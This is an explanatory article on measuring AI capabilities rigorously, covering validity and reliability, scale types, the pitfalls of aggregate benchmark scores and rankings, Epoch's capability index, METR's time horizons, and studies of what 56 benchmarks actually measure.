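# How to measure AI capabilities rigorously: expert definitions, formal models and profiles instead of single scores

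## What does it mean to measure a capability?

Capability measurement is the branch of AI evaluation that deals with what a system can do, as opposed to how it tends to behave or what happens once people use it. Evaluators mostly work with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers use the results to compare models, companies to choose products, and governments to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Much of the theory comes from psychometrics, the field of psychology that measures properties nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or reading comprehension. Some comes from metrology, the science of measurement, which deals with physical units and margins of error.

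Suppose a language model correctly answers 400 of the 500 questions in a mathematics benchmark, a score of 80%. Strictly, this shows only that it got those 400 questions right on that occasion, but readers usually want to conclude more. A modest conclusion is that the model would get roughly 80% on other questions of the same sort. A much bolder one is that it is good at mathematics, including problems with different wording, in other formats, or from somebody's actual work. Truong and Koyejo's Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* (2026) opens with a chapter on the gap between these conclusions, titled *Validity*. Adding questions makes the estimate for similar questions more precise, but it does not strengthen the claim about mathematics if the questions are a poor sample of mathematics.

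*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly these questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of questions like them). If a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval for generalized accuracy runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. One model can score clearly higher than another on the fixed 500 questions while it remains unclear which is better across the wider population.

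A few terms need definitions because people often use them loosely. An *item* is one question or task in a test, and a *benchmark* is a standard set of items. *Performance* is the share of a particular set of items that a system gets right, so it can change when the items change, even if the system doesn't. A *construct* is the property that a test is designed to measure, such as mathematical reasoning. A *capability* is what a system can do across a class of tasks. Evaluators can't observe it directly, so they infer it from behaviour. An *ability* is the numerical estimate of a capability on a defined scale. A *capability profile* is a set of these estimates, one for each dimension, such as reading or calculation. In these terms, the 80% is a performance, even if it is reported as "mathematical ability".

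Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. Kearns points out that users care less about a system's score on any particular mathematics benchmark than about whether it can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children. Keller, Steed and Bergman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similarly write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that evaluators often make claims about mathematical reasoning when they have measured accuracy at answering maths problems.

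### One score, several causes

Arithmetic word problems show why the difference matters. To solve one, a pupil has to read a short story, work out which calculation is needed, and do it. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which step the pupil got wrong.

Treutlein (2026), in *Fluency Is Good, but Comprehension Is Better*, analysed the results of 5,010 German fifth-graders on a mathematics test made up entirely of word problems, which the pupils had to read themselves. Their scores correlated at 0.59 with a separate reading comprehension test and at 0.45 with a test of non-verbal reasoning. Pupils with poor comprehension but adequate reading speed averaged almost a full standard deviation below the mean in mathematics. This does not prove that reading trouble caused their low marks, because some of them may also have been weak at mathematics, and Treutlein acknowledges that some cognitive skills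 may contribute to both subjects. Still, we cannot assume that a low mark on this test reflects only weak mathematics.

Text does not always make a problem harder. Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, gave 444 pupils in grades three to six a mixture of plain sums and word problems and found no difference in performance between the two types in any grade. How much a word-problem score depends on reading varies with the items and the test-takers, so researchers have to check it for each new combination.

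Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, ran that check on language models. They split each school word problem into formulating the calculation and carrying it out. The table gives the four versions of one example, in which a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. Its last column shows the average improvement, in percentage points, when the models wrote out their reasoning step by step (chain of thought, or CoT) before answering.

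| What the model receives | What it must return | Skill the item needs | Gain from written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story with numbers | 10 | Formulation and calculation | 62.8 |
| 12 × (50/60) | 10 | Calculation | 58.7 |
| The story with numbers | 12 × (50/60) | Formulation | 17.6 |
| The story with *x* dollars and *y* minutes | *x* × (*y*/60) | Formulation | 6.7 |

The averages cover four small Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models from 2024 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems that take two to eight steps. Without written reasoning, the models set up the right calculation far more often than they completed it. An evaluator who saw only final answers would have concluded that the models reasoned poorly and that writing out the steps greatly improved their reasoning. Most of the improvement was in arithmetic, though Cheng and colleagues add that leaked test questions may account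 for part of the gain in final answers. On SVAMP, a benchmark of one-step problems, the pattern often reversed, and even the smallest models tended to be better at doing the arithmetic than at setting up the calculation. The main cause of wrong final answers therefore differed between the two sets of problems.

Suppose a right answer requires formulating the problem correctly and then calculating correctly, and the two steps fail independently. The chance of a right answer is then the chance of formulating correctly multiplied by the chance of calculating correctly. A model that scores 80% might formulate every problem correctly and calculate correctly 80% of the time, or the reverse, or it might succeed at each step about 89% of the time. These models would need different remedies and would fail at different jobs. The overall score can't distinguish them, but separate tests of the two steps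 can. This explains the interest in capability profiles, and why NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to identify the sub-components of a construct and measure them separately.

### Reliability and validity

A test score is reliable if repeating the measurement would give the same result, and valid if it reflects the property the tester has in mind. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links reliability to random errors, which make repeated results inconsistent, and validity to systematic errors, which push results the same way every time.

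Repeating a measurement can mean several things. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) covers consistency across items, raters and subsets of the data, as well as across reruns. NIST gives an example in which average scores hide a difference in consistency. A group of models scored roughly 83% on both a set of word problems about simple tables and a set of logic questions about whether an argument is valid. On the table problems, the models answered any given question fairly consistently, and their accuracy varied more from question to question. On the logic questions, a model was more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

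A test can be highly reliable and still invalid. *Validity* describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs and which passes all its internal checks. Its items come from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the models trained on that site score highest. The scores are reproducible, but they don't show that the models can code, because they measure memory for particular solutions.

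The same chapter gives a formula that shows why more testing would not help. In simplified form, the score of a model on an item is

*Y* = λθ + γ*N* + *z*

where θ is the model's level on the construct, *N* is some irrelevant trait of the model, *z* is whatever is peculiar to that item, and λ and γ set how strongly the item depends on θ and on *N*. Many language models, for example, favour certain answer positions in multiple-choice questions. If the correct answer often sits in a favoured position, that preference enters the score through *N*. Averaging over many items shrinks the contribution of *z*, since the peculiarities of single items tend to cancel. It leaves the contribution of *N* in place, because *N* pushes on many items in the same direction. Testers who know about the position effect can shuffle the answers. When they do not know what *N* is, a single benchmark cannot separate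 it from θ.

Reliability is still necessary for validity, because a score that varies at random cannot track anything, but reliability is far from sufficient.

Two kinds of validity come up often. Construct validity is how well a test measures what its makers or users say it measures. Predictive validity is how well a measurement predicts results outside the test, such as how well scores on a coding benchmark predict an assistant's usefulness to working programmers.

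Psychologists disagree about what validity is. Denny Borsboom says a test is valid for a construct if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. In Samuel Messick's older and more widely used account, validity is how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores. *Validity* adopts Borsboom's condition as the definition and Messick's accumulation of evidence as the working method, because many different causal arrangements can produce the same scores. That seems sensible, and it means nobody can certify a benchmark as valid once and for all. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) therefore start with the claim somebody wants to make and ask whether it concerns a construct or a criterion, such as an outcome that can be checked. The same score of 80% might be decent evidence that a model would pass a certain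 exam but weak evidence that it reasons mathematically.

### What the numbers on a scale mean

The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens published the standard classification of measurement scales in 1946, and *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies it to AI. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values is meaningful. Leaderboard ranks are ordinal because they give the order of the models but not the margins between them. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. Item response theory is a family of models that relate the chance of success on an item to the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. Its ability estimates are on an interval scale if the model's assumptions hold. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another.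 Training time and energy use are on ratio scales.

Equal gains in a percentage score need not reflect equal gains in ability. A rise from 40% to 50% adds as many correct answers as a rise from 80% to 90%, ten per hundred items, but the two may require different amounts of improvement. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 100 items are about equally hard and lie just beyond what a model can do. A slight improvement could let the model answer most of them and raise its score by 25 points, while the next ten points might take a far greater improvement. The size of the jump depends on how the benchmark's designers happened to spread the difficulty.

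Equal gains in percentage points can also be unequal on other scales. Going from 40% to 50% removes a sixth of a model's errors, while going from 80% to 90% removes half. Many psychometric models use the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and on that scale the first gain is 0.41 and the second is 0.81, about twice as large. Choosing any of these scales means adopting a theory of how ability produces right answers, and that theory can be wrong.

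It may not even be possible to rank systems by capability. Perrier notes that when one system beats another on some tasks and loses to it on others, the two can't be ranked on a single scale, and a profile with several dimensions describes them better.

From here on, a *rigorous* measurement of a capability means one that has a stated definition of the construct, a scale whose properties have been specified and defended, an estimate of error, and evidence that the result is valid for the claim based on it. Of these, the 80% had at most an error estimate. Many published results have less. Keller and colleagues find that many evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured, and that some presentations of benchmark results leave out error bars.

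### From psychological testing to AI measurement science

Psychologists have worked on these problems for more than a century. They developed factor analysis to look for unobserved variables that could explain correlated scores, and later developed item response theory. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity in 1955.

According to Kearns, the convention in AI research was instead the "common task" method, which the US defence research agency DARPA adopted in the late 1980s. Researchers share a dataset, train their systems on one part, and report accuracy on the other. This suited systems with one job, such as translation, because accuracy at that job is close to what people need to know.

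General-purpose models strained that arrangement because their users bring tasks that no tester foresaw. In 2023 Wang and colleagues, a group of AI researchers and psychologists, called for a move from task-oriented to construct-oriented evaluation. They argued that adding more tasks would not solve the problem. Their example was BIG-Bench, whose roughly 200 tasks include biology and medicine but could not establish how well a model would do as a general medical assistant. They proposed using experts or statistical patterns in existing results to identify the constructs that such work draws on, writing test items for each construct, and checking that the measurements are reliable and predictive. They also warned against simply giving AI systems tests designed for people. Their evidence that constructs predict performance on new tasks came from studies of humans, such as forecasts of school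 grades from cognitive ability, so it was still a hypothesis that the same holds for AI.

Governments began working on AI measurement in earnest in late 2025. In December, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a response to the pace of AI development. NIST published its statistical report in February 2026 and opened a testing programme in July. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), the programme tests voluntarily submitted models on hidden data, to reduce the risk that they have already been trained on the test data.

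The network completed its first guidance document the same month, around the time of a meeting in Seoul described in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance tells evaluators to define the construct precisely before testing, to justify their choice of tasks against that definition, and to report uncertainty with their results. It covers the use of existing automated tests. NAAIMES left out how to build a new evaluation and how to interpret the results of any evaluation.

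## What does a single score hide, and when is it enough?

Most comparisons of AI models end in an aggregate score, one number that combines results from many items or benchmarks. The score is usually an average, which depends on choices that are seldom reported with it.

Suppose model A scores 90% on a coding benchmark and 50% on a benchmark of reading long documents, while model B scores 70% on both. Both models average 70%, but other ways of combining the same scores can put either one ahead.

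| Way of combining | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 70 | 70 | Tie |
| 60% coding, 40% reading | 74 | 70 | A |
| 40% coding, 60% reading | 66 | 70 | B |
| Mean of the log odds | 1.10 | 0.85 | A |
| Lower of the two scores | 50 | 70 | B |
| Chance of succeeding at both | 0.45 | 0.49 | B |

The weights express how much each skill matters to a buyer, and two buyers can reasonably disagree. A scores higher on log odds because gains near 100% count for more on that scale. The last row multiplies the two chances of success, again assuming independent failures. It suits a job that needs both skills every time, such as writing a program from a long specification.

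An average also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which uses voting rules to rank models, says benchmark designers should decide whether to allow this. Using the lowest score instead of the average prevents it, which makes sense for a service that has to work in every language it is offered in.

Something similar happened in September 2026 to the Intelligence Index, a prominent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to figures that Willison (2026) quoted on 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol, five points below Claude Fable 5.1 and also behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The next day Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index. It dropped a science benchmark that models had saturated, added tests of office work and of reasoning over long PDFs, and gave more weight to tests with secret questions.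 After one more revision, Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied at 53, with Muse Spark at 48 and Sol at 47. The new mix may well be better, and some of the change may come from upgrades to the grading. Still, Muse Spark's earlier lead over Astra was a result on one particular mix of tests, which was not enough to conclude that it was the more capable model.

### Tasks as voters

Some benchmarks average scores across tasks, while others count wins. Stanford's HELM, for example, has used only each task's ranking of the models and ordered the models by win rate, which is how often a model beats a random rival on a random task. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a multi-task benchmark to an election in which the tasks vote and the models are the candidates. Win rates make it possible to combine tasks measured in different units,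 but they also introduce the problems of voting systems.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet four reasonable conditions at once. The method must work for any set of votes, rank one candidate above another whenever every voter does, and give no single voter control of the result. The last condition, which win rates break, is that it must order any two candidates using only the voters' rankings of those two.

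Zhang and Hardt show this with nine tasks. Four tasks rank three models in the order 1, 2, 3. Three tasks rank them 2, 3, 1, and the other two rank them 3, 1, 2. If a model gets a win each time it outranks another on a task, models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each, and model 3 has seven. They then add a fourth model, which ranks just above model 3 on the first seven tasks and last on the other two. Model 2 beats the fourth model on all nine tasks, but model 1 beats it on only six. Model 2 now leads model 1 by 19 wins to 16 (the paper prints 17, which doesn't affect the order), although neither model has changed.

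Simple majorities do no better here. Model 1 beats model 2 on six of the nine tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five, so any ranking contradicts one of these majorities. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for conditions that prevent such cycles, drawing on Amartya Sen's 1966 theorem. Three models cannot form a cycle if, across all the tasks, one of them is never the best, never the worst or never in the middle. The example fails this condition because each model ranks first on some tasks, second on others and last on others. An evaluator can check whether real results meet the condition before publishing a ranking.

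Arrow's theorem applies only to rankings, not to averages of scores, but averages have a related weakness. Zhang and Hardt calculated the effect of replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. The models stay in the same order on that task, but the gaps between their scores shrink, so the change works like reducing the task's weight in the average. They then searched for the combination of these reductions that changed the overall ranking most.

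The overall ranking moved more when the individual tasks ranked the models more differently. On SuperGLUE, whose eight language tasks ranked models much alike, the search could move a model by 33% of the length of the list. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six very different tasks, it moved one by 86%. Across the benchmarks that use averages, disagreement among task rankings correlated at 0.96 with the share of model pairs whose order the search could reverse. The correlation was 0.61 for eleven benchmarks that use win rates, where the disturbance came from adding weaker models.

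These are close to worst cases, since the search could remove nearly all of a task's answers. But even when it had to keep at least half of them in every task, it moved an OpenLLM model by 45% of the list. This happens because the weights determine the order when tasks rank the models differently. The weights don't affect the order if all tasks rank the models alike, but then the extra tasks add little information. A designer who wants broad coverage therefore has to accept a less stable ranking or publish the separate results.

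### One scale for many benchmarks

Averages and win rates both need models to have taken the same tests, and often they haven't. Developers stop running old benchmarks once models score near 100%, and early models would score near zero on the new ones. The research organisation Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which adapts item response theory to whole benchmarks:

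score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

Here *C*<sub>*m*</sub> is the capability of model *m*, *D*<sub>*b*</sub> is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and the slope α<sub>*b*</sub> sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The curve is S-shaped, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI therefore separates models sharply when their capability is near its difficulty, but gives little information about other models.

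The fitting procedure estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Two models with no test in common can still be placed on the same scale if other models link their tests. For example, an old model may share a benchmark with a middling model, which shares a harder benchmark with a new model.

The predicted scores stay the same if we add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. The data therefore can't determine the scale's zero or unit, so Epoch sets both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A score of 140 means only that a model's estimated capability is halfway between theirs.

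Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, equal gains in capability produce equal gains in log odds on any given benchmark. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that these intervals come from the modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ. That seems right, because one could stretch the top of the scale, adjust the S-curve to match, and fit the benchmark scores equally well. The models would stay in the same order, but a steady trend could turn into an accelerating one.

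A model's ECI can shift even when nobody has retested it, because Epoch fits all the data jointly. Ho and colleagues suspect that the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well. When stronger models do well on them, the estimated difficulty can fall, and earlier models then get less credit for their partial scores. GPT-5 is one of two reference models and stays at 150 by definition, so a new result for it changes other models' scores instead.

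Epoch AI publishes ranges with its estimates. In one set of results, it put Claude Fable 5 at 161 (range 158 to 169) and Claude Opus 4.7 at 156 (range 153 to 164). These ranges overlap, which is a reason not to make much of small gaps between scores.

The choice of benchmarks indirectly sets their weights in the ECI, although nobody sets those weights by hand. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves would roughly double its influence without adding any questions. They also found patterns that a single score doesn't show. Several Claude models scored worse than their ECI implied on GeoBench, which uses images, while Claude models scored better than implied on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found that two underlying dimensions explained most of the variation in scores. The first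 was roughly what the ECI measures.

### Human hours as the unit

An ECI of 150 means nothing to someone who has never used GPT-5. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, chose a unit that everybody knows. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted the curve

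*P*(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The original 170 tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours. Picking out a shell script in a list of file names takes a person three seconds, for example, and speeding up a trading program takes eight hours. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes, and over the whole period the horizon doubled about every 207 days.

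A model's time horizon is the amount of human labour it can replace half the time (METR, 2026), though people often misread it as how long the model can work alone. This 50% success rate doesn't apply evenly to every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For users who need more reliability, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%, so o3's would be somewhere around 20 to 30 minutes.

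It also matters whose working time is measured. On a small set of problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times.

The scale has been running out of tasks at the top. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set, but only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the others. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The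 series ended there, so it has no values for the strongest current models.

A less obvious problem is that equal steps on a scale can differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the curve's shape from the data, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

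Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. So METR's chart is a good index of ability on this set of tasks, but the minutes on its axis are less reliable, at least in the middle.

### The case for one number

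One reason to publish a single score despite these problems is that most of the separate results are missing. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations and an average of seven per model. Fitting a single scale requires estimating one number per model and two per benchmark, about 255 in all. A profile of five capabilities would require estimating five numbers per model from the same seven or so scores, and many of the estimates would be little better than guesses.

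Because benchmark scores are strongly correlated, a single number also loses less information than one might fear. Ho and colleagues tested whether their combined capability estimates tracked METR's time horizons. A straight-line fit to the logarithm of the horizon had an *R*² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Some of that agreement must come from both measures rising over time, but the combined scale still did better than a typical single benchmark.

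A single scale is most useful for tracking trends. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists tracking over longer periods as a main feature, because a single benchmark may be useful for only a year or two. Ho and colleagues found on their scale that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed around April 2024. They treat such a signal as a reason to investigate, because their detector raised false alarms in 38% of simulations without any acceleration. Kwa and colleagues point out that if METR happened to pick easy tasks, every model's horizon would come out too long, but the slope of the trend would be distorted far less than the individual values.

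Moritz Hardt, co-author of the voting analysis, has made the most ambitious defence of comparing models on one scale. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he argues that rankings of models hold up where their absolute scores do not. He is also critical of benchmarks. He goes through the standard complaints, including gaming and poor transfer to the real world, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

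Hardt's main evidence comes from ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark behind the deep learning boom of the 2010s. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material built to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era model designs from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, however, often fail to carry over even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

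This is compatible with Hardt's finding that rankings on multi-task benchmarks are fragile, because ImageNet is in effect one task. When Zhang and Hardt split its 1,000 categories into 20 artificial tasks, the overall ranking barely moved under the same disturbances that greatly changed OpenLLM's ranking. Rankings replicate when the tests rank the models similarly, and a mixture of coding, reading and image tests may have no single ranking to replicate. The ImageNot researchers also retrained every design on the new data, which nobody does when comparing finished commercial models. Hardt's evidence is therefore strong for research on methods within one field but weaker for ranking chatbots.

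### Decisions that need only one number

If one model is better on every relevant benchmark, it wins under any positive weights. Otherwise, a buyer can vary the weights over the range that colleagues might defend and see whether the leader changes. In the example at the start, the leader changes at exactly equal weights, so an average is useless for choosing between A and B. If A had scored 68% on reading instead of 50%, it would lead unless reading carried more than about 91% of the weight, and the average would be enough to choose between them.

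Answers to broad questions about the state of the field often hold when a different index is used. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits how academic papers represent AI capabilities, using the ECI to place models relative to the frontier. Two of its main results kept the same direction when it used the Artificial Analysis index or the Arena's Elo ratings, which are based on people's votes between pairs of answers. A single score is also enough to follow the frontier over several years, to see that a model is a generation behind, or to cut a list of forty general-purpose models to five.

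A single score is not enough for choosing among those five for a particular job, especially one that needs several skills at once. It is also a poor basis for deciding whether a model is dangerous in one field. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable within their domain, and it calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A government worried about cyberattacks would need the cybersecurity index, since a model built for hacking could have an unremarkable general score.

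## What makes a capability test invalid?

A separate index for cybersecurity is useful only if its tests measure cybersecurity skill. A test can fail to measure the intended ability in two basic ways. It can leave out part of that ability, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation, or something other than that ability can raise or lower the scores, which they call construct-irrelevant variance.

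A test can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure. Pupils take AIME, an American school mathematics competition, without calculators, so the setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) points out that a benchmark made only of AIME questions would not predict how well a model copes with larger numbers.

bAbI, an older set of short reasoning exercises, has the other fault. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on it and told them to reply in a single word. But 52 of the 1,000 questions needed a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that obeyed the instruction and replied "west" got no credit, and 47 models scored zero on all 52 questions. Desai and colleagues dropped bAbI from their analysis because its scores depended more on the answer format than on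 reasoning.

Fixing one of these faults can make another worse. A test that omits part of a capability needs more varied and realistic tasks, but realistic tasks usually require other skills too. Replacing multiple-choice questions, which rarely resemble real use, with free-text questions makes a test more realistic but harder to mark fairly.

### How often designers check

Bean and colleagues reviewed how benchmark designers deal with these problems. They narrowed 46,114 papers presented at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Then 29 experts read them.

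Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, although nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The 53.4% figure is generous, since it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through these conferences.

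Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to designers:

1. Define the property precisely, say what the definition excludes, and measure any sub-components separately.
2. Keep other skills out of the score, for example by testing separately whether a model can produce the required answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of tasks, not just those that are easy to obtain.
4. When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
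5. Prepare for contamination, for instance by keeping some items secret.
6. Report uncertainty, and use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Study the errors to see whether they come from a lack of the capability or from something else.
8. Explain why the tasks and the scoring method are a good measure of the property.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. Its designers knew that arithmetic could distort a test of reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would rather change the benchmark so that every model can answer with a mathematical expression for the marking software to calculate. This would remove the arithmetic where models made mistakes in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

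### Comparing tests with each other

Designers can also look for both faults in the results. Tests of the same construct should rank test-takers similarly (convergent evidence), and tests of different constructs should agree less (discriminant evidence). For example, Kearns says that scores on MATH, FrontierMath and other mathematics benchmarks should converge to some degree if they all measure mathematical reasoning.

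Agreement between two tests isn't enough to show that they're valid, because they can agree for the wrong reason. For example, both might be multiple-choice and favour models that are good at eliminating options. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske therefore proposed measuring several constructs, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations.

In *BenchMIRT* (2026), the American research institute Ai2 analysed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Ai2 didn't label the benchmarks by purpose, but its statistical method still found two main abilities, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. The table shows how five of the benchmarks correlated with each ability.

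| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with general reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| GPQA | Reasoning | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| StrongReject | Safety | −0.16 | −0.84 |
| BBQ | Safety (social bias) | 0.85 | −0.06 |

Only a correlation's distance from zero matters here, because the direction of a scale estimated in this way is arbitrary. The minus signs on the safety tests therefore don't mean that they measure danger. The first four benchmarks correlate strongly with the ability they are meant to measure and much less with the other. BBQ is meant to measure safety, but its correlations resemble those of a reasoning test.

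These figures probably make the benchmarks look somewhat better than they are, because Ai2 estimated the two abilities from the same benchmarks it then compared them with. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and a different set of benchmarks might have produced different abilities.

### What 56 benchmarks measure

Desai and colleagues, including Truong and Koyejo, tested 53 models on a larger and more varied set of 56 benchmarks. They dropped four that barely separated the models and four, including bAbI, whose rankings depended on the answer format. They grouped the other 48 by what the designers said they measured, and checked how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models. The work was due to appear at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in October 2026, according to the news site TecnoAndroid.

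Safety tests with the same label often gave conflicting results. Many correlations among bias tests were near or below zero, as were many among tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. A good result on one bias test is therefore little reason to expect a good result on another. The tests may still be well made, since a word like "bias" can cover several properties that have little to do with each other.

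Capability tests with the same label agreed much better than safety tests did, with average correlations 0.29 higher. But except for summarisation tests, they agreed just as well with capability tests that had a different label. For instance, a reasoning test often correlated as strongly with a knowledge test as with another reasoning test.

The answers to individual questions led to the same conclusion. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted two item response models, one that gave each AI system a single ability and one that gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. They then compared how well the two predicted answers they had held back. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one.

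Using separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning tests, but by only 0.011 for pairs of a reasoning test and a knowledge test. So the distinction between reasoning and knowledge did not improve the predictions. The method can detect a distinction when there is one, since the gain was 0.062 for pairs that combined a test of refusing harmful requests with a test of wrongly refusing harmless ones.

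This doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same capability in language models. The models whose size is public ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to beat small ones at almost everything. Similarly, height and vocabulary would correlate strongly among children aged 4 to 14, although they are different things. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't correct for general differences in strength. A fairer test of whether two capabilities differ would compare models of similar overall strength or correct for those differences statistically.

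The study also found signs that a test's design can affect its scores more than its subject does. Several bias benchmarks have separate scores for gender and race. If they measured what they are supposed to, one benchmark's gender score would correlate more with another benchmark's gender score than with its own race score. Instead, it correlated more with its own race score, and the average correlations differed by 0.72.

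In a separate comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, sharing an answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a construct. That evidence is weaker because nearly all the refusal tests used a language model to mark the answers, while none of the others did. This makes it hard to tell whether the refusal tests stood apart because of the marking method or because refusal differs from the other two constructs.

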